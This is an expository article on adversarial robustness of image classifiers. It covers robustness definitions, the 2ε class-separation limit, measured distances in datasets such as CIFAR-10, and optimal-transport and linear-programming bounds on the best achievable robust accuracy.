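# Robustness in an l_p ball when inputs of different classes lie close together

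## What it means to be robust in a norm ball

A machine-learning classifier is adversarially robust if it still gives correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Most research on the subject concerns images. Szegedy and colleagues coined the name *adversarial example* for such a changed input, after finding pairs of pictures that looked the same to people but that a neural network put in different classes. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that people working on spam filters had met the problem years earlier. After more than a decade of work, neural networks are still far less robust than human vision, according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

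To study robustness, researchers usually fix a small distance and require a classifier to give the correct label to every input within that distance of each data point. These inputs form a ball around the point. If two data points of different classes are so close that their balls overlap, no classifier can meet this requirement at both.

### Images as points, and distances between them

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. For an image, the input is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each colour at each pixel. The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). With three colours per pixel, each image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1. An image is therefore a point in a 3,072-dimensional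 space, and a classifier divides that space into ten regions. A neural network computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score.

An l_p norm measures the size of a change to a list of numbers. To compute it, you raise the absolute change in each number to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. With p = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the limit, l_∞, is that largest change. For example, if an image with only three numbers changes from (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) to (0.53, 0.20, 0.86), the absolute changes are 0.03, 0 and 0.04. The l_∞ distance is 0.04, and the l_2 distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

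The l_p ball of radius ε around an image contains every input whose l_p distance from it is at most ε. Most experiments on CIFAR-10 use the l_∞ norm with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. The denominator is 255 because computers store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255. This radius lets each of an image's 3,072 values move up or down by as many as eight steps, independently of the others. If every value is at least eight steps from both 0 and 255, each has 17 possibilities, so the ball contains 17^3072 images that a file can store, a number with almost 3,800 digits.

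The choice of norm matters as much as the radius. On CIFAR-10, the usual l_2 ball has radius 0.5, and neither it nor the l_∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains the other. Within the l_2 ball, an adversary can change a single value by half its full range, which would leave the l_∞ ball, or change every value equally by a little over two steps of 1/255. A corner of the l_∞ ball, where every value has moved by eight steps, lies at l_2 distance 1.74 from the centre, outside the l_2 ball.

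The radius 8/255 is a convention with no special mathematical significance. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) adopts radii already standard in the literature, which are meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same across the ball. It uses 4/255 for ImageNet, which contains larger photographs.

### Three different demands

For a data point x with label y and a ball around it, "the classifier is robust at x" can mean any of the following.

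- *Stability*: the classifier gives the same output at every point of the ball, right or wrong.
- *Constant-in-the-ball robustness*: the classifier gives y, the label of the centre, at every point of the ball.
- *Exact-in-the-ball robustness*: the classifier gives every point of the ball that point's own true label.

Definitions of "robust" vary across the literature. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a classifier "robust" at x if its output is constant across the ball, and "astute" if that output is also the true label y. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what the output at a perturbed input has to match: the classifier's own output at the centre, the true label of the centre, or the true label of the perturbed input. Most benchmarks use the true label of the centre.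 Robust accuracy, the standard metric, is the share of data points for which a classifier gives that label throughout the ball.

Stability alone is easy to achieve. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything is stable at every image and every radius, but it is right on only 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, because the test set holds 1,000 of each class. Its ordinary and robust accuracy are both 10%. Stability is useful when the classifier is also right at the centre of the ball, and the two conditions together are constant-in-the-ball robustness.

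The other two demands agree as long as the true label does not change inside the ball. They differ when a class boundary, where the true label changes, runs through it. In an example on a number line, the true class is A below 0.50 and B from 0.50 upwards. The data point is 0.48, so its label is A, and the radius is 0.05, so the ball runs from 0.43 to 0.53 and includes some of B. Of the four classifiers compared here, three each predict A below a threshold, the classifier's decision boundary, and B from there on.

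| Classifier | Same output across the ball | Label of the centre across the ball | True label at every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.50 (the truth itself) | no | no | yes |
| Threshold at 0.51 | no | no | no |
| Threshold at 0.55 | yes | yes | no |
| Always B | yes | no | no |

The classifier that labels every input correctly fails the standard test because it answers B at 0.52. The classifier with its threshold at 0.55 passes because it wrongly answers A there. With the threshold at 0.51, the classifier mislabels 0.505 as A, and it also fails the standard test because it answers B at 0.52 although the centre is an A. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) illustrates the same situation in two dimensions.

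In symbols the difference is a single letter. Write h for the classifier, c for the true labelling and B(x, ε) for the ball. Following Gourdeau and colleagues, the two risks, which are the probabilities of failure for a randomly drawn data point x, are:

constant-in-the-ball risk = Pr( some z in B(x, ε) has h(z) ≠ c(x) )

exact-in-the-ball risk = Pr( some z in B(x, ε) has h(z) ≠ c(z) )

Robust error is the constant-in-the-ball risk, and robust accuracy is one minus it. Neither this risk nor the exact-in-the-ball risk bounds the other, as the table suggests. They differ most sharply in how they treat a perfect classifier. If h equals c, the exact-in-the-ball risk is zero by definition, whereas the constant-in-the-ball risk can be anything up to 1. Gourdeau and colleagues give an extreme case in which inputs are strings of bits, distance is the number of bits that differ, and the label indicates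 whether a chosen set of positions holds an odd number of ones. Flipping any one of those bits flips the label, so at radius one the true labelling fails the constant-in-the-ball test at every input. More generally, *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) notes that an optimal classifier can have zero risk under the exact version, while the best classifier under the constant version may still have some.

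The constant version is preferable mainly because it can be checked. Testing it at x requires only the classifier and the label of x. Testing the exact version requires the true label of every image in the ball, and nobody has labelled those images. If the radius is small enough that the true label never changes within the ball, the two versions are equivalent. Whether this holds for real images, and whether a constant label is sensible when it doesn't, are separate questions.

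Measured robustness can depend heavily on the definition. Diochnos and colleagues studied classifiers of bit strings that answer yes only if every bit on some list is 1, with inputs drawn uniformly at random. They measured robustness as the average number of bits an adversary has to flip. Suppose the true rule lists 4 bits and the learned rule lists 100. By their formulas, changing the learned rule's output takes about 50 flips on average, because about half of its 100 bits start at 0. Making the learned rule wrong takes at most 5, because the adversary can set the true rule's bits to 1, which makes the correct answer yes while the learned rule almost always still answers no. The same classifier is therefore at least ten times as robust under stability as under the exact version. The constant version gives a figure of the same order as stability.

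### Inputs whose label is uncertain

So far every input has had one true label. Real data are less tidy. Imagine a blurred photograph that seven people in ten would call a cat and three a dog. The *Bayes classifier* is the classifier that picks the likeliest label for every input, here "cat", and the *Bayes error* is the error that even it makes:

Bayes error = average over x of ( 1 − the probability of the likeliest label at x )

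If 5% of images were like the blurred one and the rest were clear, the Bayes error would be 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5%, and no classifier could do better on unperturbed images. Where labels are uncertain, the Bayes classifier's choice is the obvious substitute for the "true label" in the exact-in-the-ball demand. The constant-in-the-ball demand can instead use whatever label the data point came with.

A Bayes error of zero does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. It means that no single input belongs to two classes, but inputs of different classes can still lie very close together. On the number line above, the Bayes error is zero and the problem at 0.48 remains. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) defines a corresponding notion for the adversarial setting with two classes. The *adversarial Bayes classifier* minimises the probability that an adversary can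 cause an input to be misclassified. Its robust error is never below the Bayes error, because the adversary can always leave the input unchanged.

### How researchers train for robustness and measure it

The most widely used way to make a network robust is adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce a loss L, a number that says how badly the network's output fits the label. Adversarial training reduces the worst loss in the ball instead:

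minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of ( the maximum over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

In practice, training alternates between the two halves of this formula. For a given training image, projected gradient descent works out which direction of change in each pixel value would raise the loss, takes a small step that way, pulls any value that has left the ball back in, and repeats. Training then updates the network to assign the original image's label, y, to the image this search found. Adversarial training therefore builds in the demand that the network's prediction stay constant within the ball.

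Computing robust accuracy exactly for an l_p ball is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so researchers attack the network and count the images on which the attack fails. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust at that image, but a better attack might succeed where this one failed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certified methods, which prove that no attack can succeed, give lower bounds, but Croce and colleagues leave them out of their benchmark because these bounds are often far below the true value.

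A weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is for trivial reasons. If a network's scores are very large, the loss on a correctly classified image is so close to zero that its gradient, which the attack follows, rounds to exactly zero in computer arithmetic. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) divided all the scores of one published CIFAR-10 network with this defect by a constant. The standard attack then started working, even though the division doesn't change any of the network's decisions.

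Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the output, and the fourth uses up to 5,000 queries to the network instead of gradients. Each attack runs on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, with a drop of more than 10% for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the ultimate attack.

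RobustBench is the public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. It excludes networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run their own optimisation on each input, since standard attacks tend to fail on these even when they are not robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 98 models in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table, the best of them with 75.28% robust accuracy. Such figures probably still overstate robustness somewhat. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built new combinations of attacks that did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences in the l_2 norm and 10 of 13 in l_∞. They point out that AutoAttack doesn't show how far it is from the worst case. They also found that the ranking depends on the radius, with 17 defences shifting by five places or more in the l_2 table when they moved ε away from the benchmark's value on CIFAR-10.

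All of these instruments evaluate one trained network at a time. A score of 75% is possible both when a perfect classifier exists but nobody has found it and when the data rule one out. Telling these cases apart requires considering every possible classifier, including those nobody could train. Given a distribution of labelled inputs, a norm l_p and a radius ε, does any function give every input within ε of a data point that point's label? If not, what is the highest robust accuracy any function can reach? Do real image data rule out a perfect classifier at the radii people use?

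## How far apart the classes must be

The *separation* of a set of labelled images is the smallest distance between two images of different classes. If the separation is greater than 2ε, some function is perfectly robust on the set, meaning it gives every input within ε of an image that image's label. If the separation is 2ε or less, no function can be perfectly robust.

### Why the limit is 2ε

Suppose x₁ is a cat, x₂ is a dog, and the distance D between them is at most 2ε. Let m = (x₁ + x₂)/2 be their midpoint, which for images is the value-by-value average of the two. Since m − x₁ = (x₂ − x₁)/2, the distance from m to x₁ is D/2, which is at most ε. The same holds for x₂, so m lies in the balls of radius ε around both points. A classifier that is robust at x₁ must label m "cat", and one that is robust at x₂ must label it "dog". A classifier gives each input only one label, so no classifier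 can be robust at both points.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, use this argument to prove that if a classifier is robust at two points and labels them differently, the points lie more than 2ε apart. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so a bigger network or more training data does not remove this requirement. The proof works in every l_p norm, because halving a difference halves its norm. The exact midpoint may have brightness values that an image file cannot store, but in the l_∞ norm this makes no difference. With ε = 8/255, for example, any two storable values at most 16 steps of 1/255 apart have a storable value within eight steps of both.

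If D is greater than 2ε, the two balls have no point in common. If some input were within ε of both x₁ and x₂, then x₁ and x₂ would be at most 2ε apart, by the triangle inequality.

The effect of a conflict on accuracy depends on whether D is also below ε. If it is, each data point lies inside the other's ball, and an adversary can turn the cat picture into the dog picture. A classifier that is robust at x₁ then labels x₂ "cat" too, which is wrong even without an attack. If D lies between ε and 2ε, neither data point is in the other's ball, and the two robustness requirements conflict only on inputs between them, which may not occur in any dataset. A classifier can then label both data points correctly and be robust at one of them, so it can reach 100% ordinary accuracy but not 100% robust accuracy.

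The midpoint m can't be both a cat and a dog, so its true label differs from that of at least one of the two centres. Whenever there is a conflict, the true label therefore changes inside at least one ball, and if D is at most ε, it changes inside both. Under exact-in-the-ball robustness there is no conflict, however close the two points are.

The number line from the previous section, where the class changes from A to B at 0.50 and the radius is 0.05, shows both cases. A point of class A at 0.48 and a point of class B at 0.56 are 0.08 apart, and their balls overlap from 0.51 to 0.53. The classifier with its threshold at 0.55 is robust at 0.48. It is also correct at 0.56, but not robust there, because it classifies 0.52 as A. If the second point is at 0.52 instead, the distance is 0.04, and any classifier that is robust at 0.48 must wrongly label the second point A.

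### Why robustness cannot hold at every input

The condition above concerns robustness at the data points. Only a classifier that gives every input the same answer can be robust at every possible input, although robustness everywhere would be a more natural requirement, since an adversary might start from any picture.

If a classifier is stable at every image at the usual l_∞ radius of 8/255, it must give every image the same label. Consider a straight line from any image to any other, say from a cat to a truck, divided into moves that change each pixel value by at most 8. Since 32 × 8 is more than 255, 32 moves are always enough. Each image along the way lies in the ball around the one before it, so the classifier gives them both the same label, and the truck ends up with the same label as the cat. The same argument works for a smaller radius, but with more moves.

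In *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, Turnbull and Čevora (2023) prove a version without a fixed radius. Suppose each input has some neighbourhood, however small, in which the label stays the same. Then the inputs labelled 0 form an open set, and so do the inputs labelled 1. A connected space, one that is all in one piece, can't be divided into two open sets that don't overlap unless one of them is empty. So every classifier on a connected space that gives more than one label has inputs at which an arbitrarily small change alters the label. Turnbull and Čevora don't think this has to matter in practice, provided that such inputs fill only a tiny part of the space.

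Leino and colleagues deal with the problem by letting the classifier answer "no prediction". They call a classifier *globally robust* if no two inputs within ε of each other get different labels, not counting "no prediction" as a label. This puts strips of "no prediction" at least ε wide between the classes, and the hope is that no natural images fall in them. In effect, the classifier returns a label only when it can guarantee that the label is stable within ε/2.

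The chain argument also applies to the data themselves. The *support* of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. Suppose natural images formed a connected support, so that a cat could turn into a dog through a continuous series of pictures that could all occur. If every picture also had a definite label, the separation between the classes would be zero. Perfect robustness at a positive radius is therefore possible only if the support falls into separate pieces, with a gap between the classes.

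### A classifier that works when the gap is wide enough

When the separation is greater than 2ε, balls of different classes don't overlap, so a classifier can give every input in a ball the label of the ball's centre without giving any input two labels. This classifier is perfectly robust, whatever labels it gives to inputs outside the balls.

The output of such a classifier can jump anywhere, which makes it a poor model of a neural network, whose scores change continuously. Yang and colleagues construct a better one. They call a distribution *r-separated* if any two points of different classes in its support are at least 2r apart. For each class i they define a score, and the prediction g(x) is the class with the smallest score:

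f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest point of class i) / r

g(x) = the class i for which f_i(x) is smallest

The proof that this works has three steps.

1. Moving x by a distance t changes its distance to any class by at most t, again by the triangle inequality, so each score changes by at most t/r. A function whose rate of change has a ceiling like this is called *Lipschitz*, and here the ceiling is 1/r. If x moves by r or less, no score changes by more than 1.
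2. At a data point x of class y, f_y(x) is 0, because x itself belongs to the class. Every other class is at least 2r away, so every other score is at least 2.
3. After an adversary has moved x by up to r, the score of class y is therefore at most 1 and every other score is at least 1. Class y still has the smallest score, so the prediction is still y.

For example, let r be 0.05, and suppose class A has points at 0.30 and 0.40 on the number line and class B has points at 0.52 and 0.70. The point 0.40 has scores of 0 for A and 2.4 for B. If an adversary moves it to 0.45, the scores become 1 and 1.4, and the prediction is still A.

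The third step has a gap, since "at most 1" and "at least 1" allow a tie. If the B at 0.52 moves to 0.50, the separation is exactly 2r and both scores at 0.45 are 1. This input lies in the balls of both 0.40 and 0.50, so the classifier fails at one of them however it breaks the tie. This is the midpoint argument again, because two closed balls of radius r touch when their centres are exactly 2r apart. Yang and colleagues state their theorem for a separation of at least 2r and robustness at radius r, but strictly speaking it needs either a larger separation or a smaller radius. Leino and colleagues avoid the problem by using a strict inequality in their lemma. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025), which concerns how many parameters a network needs to fit a dataset robustly, avoids it by always using a radius less than half the separation.

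### The distances in real image datasets

Yang and colleagues then measured the separation between classes in four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes, which they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels). For each training and test image, they used exact search to find the closest training image with a different label in the l_∞ norm. The table compares the smallest distances with twice the radius they took as typical for each dataset.

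| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ε. SVHN has the smallest margin, with a distance 1.5 times 2ε, while the distances for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are more than three times 2ε. The margin on Restricted ImageNet looks very large partly because the radius is so small, but even at the radius of 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, 2ε would be only 0.031.

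The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training images: both copies of a picture labeled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and one very noisy image. In Restricted ImageNet they found three pictures that each appear twice, once labeled as a cat and once as a dog, and two noisy images. With the duplicates included, the separation is zero, and no classifier can be right about both copies of a picture, even without an adversary. Each of these conflicts lowers a classifier's best possible accuracy only slightly.

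Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, found a similar minimum distance between differently labelled images when they pooled the training and test sets of CIFAR-10. It was 0.211765, or 54 steps of 1/255. The closest balls would touch at a radius of 27/255, so 26/255 is the largest whole number of steps at which a perfect classifier exists for CIFAR-10. That is more than three times the usual radius. Siedel and colleagues could use 27/255 because they tested random noise, which has zero probability of landing exactly where two balls touch. Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, looked at all pairs of differently labelled training images instead of only the closest one. The share of pairs within a given l_∞ distance falls very quickly as the distance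 shrinks, and they call it negligible at 0.3.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, reproduced the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results and added two datasets. STL-10, which has larger photographs, has a minimum distance of 0.369 between training images. For CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in a hundred classes, they report 0.067, one step of 1/255 above the 0.063 that a radius of 8/255 requires. But they also report minimum distances of zero for CIFAR-100 in the l_1 and l_2 norms. These results can't all describe the same pairs of images, because two images at l_2 distance zero are identical and so also have l_∞ distance zero. If the zeros are correct, CIFAR-100 contains identical pictures with different labels, as SVHN does, and 0.067 might be the minimum when those pairs are excluded.

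### The case that no trade-off is inherent

Networks trained for robustness usually lose ordinary accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary training had 93.81% accuracy on the test images and zero robust accuracy. A network with adversarial training had 83.51% and 43.51%. Yang and colleagues concluded from their theorem and measurements that this trade-off is avoidable, though some researchers had concluded otherwise. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier with perfect ordinary accuracy and perfect robust accuracy exists, so something other than the data must cause the loss.

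They attribute the low robust accuracy on test images to training. The adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images, 50 points higher than on the test images, so its robustness generalised poorly. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the original and the perturbed image, dropout cut the gap from 43 points to 26 and raised robust accuracy on the test images from 48.58% to 52.32%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Robust accuracy was still far below the 100% that the theorem allows.

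They also checked that an ordinary network can represent a robust classifier by training networks with access to the test images. This would invalidate a benchmark result, but it is legitimate for showing that such a classifier exists. On CIFAR-10 this gave 100% ordinary accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy at radius 0.031. The robust accuracy is only an upper bound, but it is good evidence that neither the CIFAR-10 test set nor the network's capacity explains why the best published robust accuracy is about 75%.

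The main opposing theoretical argument came from Tsipras and colleagues, who constructed a distribution on which any classifier with high accuracy must have low robust accuracy. One feature of each input usually equals the label, and each of the many others is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean depends slightly on the label. Yang and colleagues reply that normal distributions have infinite tails, so the two classes overlap, and that the result holds only for radii at least as large as the distance between the means. They argue that real images are nothing like this. Both theorems can be true, because the disagreement is about whether real classes overlap.

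Park and colleagues object that separation isn't enough. They tested the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the closest training image. With l_∞ distance, it classified only 18.23% of CIFAR-10 test images and 4.53% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. They explain that images of the same class can be as far apart as 1.0, the maximum l_∞ distance, while images of different classes can be as close as 0.21, so an image's nearest neighbour often belongs to another class. They conclude that the trade-off is inherent in the input space.

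I don't think that follows.

As Lassance and colleagues point out, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives the same output everywhere within half the class separation of a training image. On CIFAR-10 it therefore has perfect robust accuracy on the training set at radius 8/255, yet it classifies fewer than one in five new images correctly. This doesn't rule out a better classifier, but it shows that separation alone guarantees little about performance on new images.

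Learning a robust classifier can be hard even when the whole distribution is separated. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, studied two classes that a flat boundary can separate with a gap of at least r on either side, so that a perfectly robust linear classifier exists. With n training examples in d dimensions, a standard algorithm reaches an ordinary error of order 1/n on such data. But they prove that every learning algorithm has a robust error of at least order d/n on some distribution of this kind, because it needs examples close to the gap to locate the boundary precisely. If the gap exceeds r by a margin γ, the dependence on dimension disappears, and one algorithm reaches a robust error of order 1/(γ²n). So a dataset that only just satisfies the 2ε condition could still be very hard to learn from.

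### What a sample shows about the distribution

The theorem applies to the support of a distribution, while the measurements cover some tens of thousands of images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution, and that the supports of two classes may come close together in the limit of infinite data. They claim that such close pairs are too rare to turn up in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness should be possible there. Extending this claim beyond the test sets requires assuming that the data are representative of the support.

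That assumption is a strong one in high dimensions, because points drawn at random almost never lie close together, whatever their labels. This is especially clear for the l_∞ distance, under which two images are far apart if even one of their values differs a lot. If two identical classes both consist of inputs whose values are uniformly random between 0 and 1, the chance that two inputs are within 0.062 of each other in a given value is about 12%. With 100 values per input, the chance that they are that close in all of them is about 10^−92, while a training set of 50,000 has only about 1.25 billion pairs. The classes would look perfectly separated in the sample, although they overlap everywhere. You would expect to find a pair that close only if each input had about ten values or fewer.

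*High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020) gives a related result. If 2.7 million points are drawn uniformly from a 100-dimensional ball, then with probability above 0.99, each point can be separated from all the others by a hyperplane. This is a different kind of separation, but it has the same cause.

The calculation exaggerates because neighbouring pixels in real images, unlike those in random noise, are usually similar. Yang and colleagues' data provide better evidence. To show that real classes are further apart than arbitrary ones, they gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. The smallest distance between training images with different labels fell from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10. Both lower figures still exceed 2ε, so by the theorem a perfectly robust classifier exists for a CIFAR-10 training set with random labels,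 even though there is nothing to learn and no classifier could expect to be right about more than one new image in ten. Passing the 2ε test is therefore very weak evidence that the classes are separate in the underlying distribution. On SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, random labels reduced the minimum to 0.012 and zero, so there the test does at least distinguish real labels from random ones, once the duplicates and noisy images are removed.

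None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 2ε of a differently labelled training image. If the test images are a random sample, then with 95% confidence fewer than about three in 10,000 new images from the same source would lie that close to one. This bound covers only conflicts with the 50,000 training images. Perfect robustness on the distribution also depends on, for example, the share of cat pictures that lie within 2ε of a dog picture nobody has collected. Yang and colleagues note that standard datasets are quite clean. Pictures that people would label differently are therefore probably scarcer in them than in the world.

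On the benchmark test sets that researchers use to compute robust accuracy, the data don't rule out a score of 100% at the usual radii. For natural images in general, nobody has measured the separation between classes, so theorists have to assume an answer. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Zhang and Sun (2024) assume in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that the classes overlap. They start from a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog, and derive an upper limit of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy for CIFAR-10.

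## The best robust accuracy a dataset allows

The highest robust accuracy any classifier can reach on a finite dataset depends only on which of the balls around its points overlap. You can therefore compute it without training a classifier or making an assumption like Zhang and Sun's about how the classes overlap in the underlying distribution.

### Two classes

The *conflict graph* of a dataset has a vertex for each data point and an edge between any two points that have different labels and lie at most 2ε apart. By the 2ε argument of the previous section, no classifier is robust at both ends of an edge, but if a set of points has no edges inside it, some classifier is robust at all of them. The points where the best classifier is not robust therefore form a smallest set that includes at least one end of every edge, called a *minimum vertex cover*.

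For example, take six points on a number line, with class A at 0, 5 and 6, class B at 1.5, 6.5 and 20, and ε = 1. Three pairs of points from opposite classes conflict because they are at most 2 apart: 0 and 1.5, 5 and 6.5, and 6 and 6.5. Giving up 6.5 removes two of these conflicts, and giving up either 0 or 1.5 removes the third. Giving up one point is not enough, because no point is in all three conflicts. The best robust accuracy is therefore 4/6, although a classifier can label all six points correctly without an adversary. With ε = 0.5, only 6 and 6.5 conflict, and the best robust accuracy is 5/6.

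More conflicts do not always lower the best robust accuracy. As ε grows from 0.75 to just under 7, the number of conflicts in this example rises from three to six, but the best robust accuracy stays at 4/6 because giving up the points 1.5 and 6.5 removes every conflict. At ε = 7, the points 6 and 20 also conflict, and the best robust accuracy drops to 3/6. It can't drop further, since a classifier that always predicts A is robustly correct at three points.

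In graph theory, a set of conflicts that have no points in common is called a *matching*. The classifier must lose at least one point from each conflict in a matching, so the size of the largest matching is a lower bound on the number of losses. In the example, the pairs 0 and 1.5, and 6 and 6.5, form a matching of size two. With two classes, every line joins an A to a B, and by the König–Egerváry theorem the largest matching in such a graph has the same size as the smallest vertex cover. If all points have the same weight, the lowest possible robust error is therefore the size of the largest matching divided by the number of points, and standard algorithms compute it quickly.

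The adversary can also use the matching to attack, by moving both points of each matched pair to their midpoint, where any label is wrong for at least one of them.

The example also has a trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy that no training method can remove. Any classifier that reaches a robust accuracy of 4/6 must be robust at 6. The ball around 6 contains 6.5, so the classifier mislabels 6.5 and its ordinary accuracy is at most 5/6. A classifier that labels all six points correctly is robust at no more than three of them (5, 20 and one of 0 and 1.5). The trade-off arises because 6 and 6.5 are less than ε apart. If all differently labelled points were more than ε apart, one classifier could reach both the best robust accuracy and 100% ordinary accuracy.

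### From datasets to distributions

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extended the matching argument to any two-class distribution. Optimal transport is the theory of how to turn one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and pair them off so that each cat goes with one dog. Charge nothing for a pair whose balls overlap and 1 for any other pair. Let C be the lowest average charge that any way of pairing can achieve. Then

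lowest robust error = (1 − C) / 2

In a share 1 − C of the pairs, the cat and dog conflict. A classifier fails on at least one animal in each of these pairs, so its robust error is at least (1 − C)/2. In the example with ε = 1, two of the three A points can be paired with a conflicting B point, so C is 1/3 and the lowest robust error is 1/3, or two of the six points.

*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* gives a simpler proof of this formula, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) extends it to classes that are not equally common. The second paper also proves an equivalent result, that the lowest robust error is the Bayes error after an adversary shifts the distribution of each class, moving no point by more than ε, to make the two classes as hard to tell apart as possible. When ε is zero, this is the ordinary Bayes error.

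Bhagoji and colleagues solved one case exactly: two classes that follow normal distributions with the same spread and opposite means, μ and −μ. The best classifier there is linear at every radius. Suppose that each value in the input varies independently with standard deviation 1, and that the adversary can change each value by up to ε. The adversary can then shift the mean of each value towards zero by ε, and only what is left over helps the classifier:

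lowest robust error = Q( √( sum over i of max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)² ) )

Here Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Suppose one value has a mean of 1, a hundred others have a mean of 0.1, and ε = 0.1. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error uses all of the values, and has an ordinary error of 8% and a robust error of 26%. The most robust classifier ignores the hundred weak values, because the adversary can erase them, and has an ordinary error of 16% and a robust error of 18%.

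So there is a real trade-off here, of the kind that Tsipras and colleagues described.

### Three or more classes

With three classes, three balls can overlap at a single input, so pairs alone no longer describe the problem. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a *conflict hypergraph*. Its *hyperedges* are the sets of points, each from a different class, whose balls share at least one input. A hyperedge can contain a single point, two points like a line in the conflict graph, or more, up to the number of classes.

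They also let the classifier answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the input. The adversary knows the probabilities but not the outcome. For each data point v, let p_v be its weight in the dataset, and let q_v be the probability of a correct answer at the worst input in its ball. The highest robust accuracy is the solution of a linear program, which is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

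maximise the sum over v of p_v q_v

subject to q_v ≥ 0 for every point v, and (sum of q_v over the points in e) ≤ 1 for every hyperedge e

The constraints are necessary because the points in a hyperedge have different labels and their balls share an input, where the labels' probabilities can't add up to more than 1. They are also sufficient, because for any q that satisfies them, a classifier can give each class, at each input, the largest q_v of any point of that class whose ball contains the input. The points these values come from form a hyperedge, so the probabilities add up to at most 1, and the classifier can assign the remainder to any class.

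The smallest case in which randomness helps has three points u, v and w of equal weight, one from each of three classes, where each pair of balls overlaps but no input lies in all three. In the l_2 norm, the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides between 1.73ε and 2ε are an example. A deterministic classifier can be robust at only one of the three points, so its robust accuracy is at most 1/3. A randomised classifier can toss a coin between the two labels wherever two balls overlap. It then gives each point its correct label with probability at least 1/2, even at the worst input, so its robust accuracy is 1/2. This is the best possible, since adding up the three pairwise constraints, such as q_u + q_v ≤ 1, gives 2(q_u + q_v + q_w) ≤ 3. If the three balls have an input in common, the constraint is q_u + q_v + q_w ≤ 1, and randomness doesn't help.

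For general weights, the best robust accuracy is the largest of p_u, p_v, p_w and 1/2 if only pairs overlap, and the largest of p_u, p_v and p_w if all three share a common overlap. Dai and colleagues print these two formulas as the optimal loss L*, but their linear program gives them as 1 − L*. With three equal weights and a common overlap, the printed formula gives an optimal loss of 1/3, but no classifier can have robust accuracy above 1/3, so the optimal loss is 2/3. With equal weights and only pairwise overlaps, the error doesn't show because the loss and the accuracy are both 1/2.

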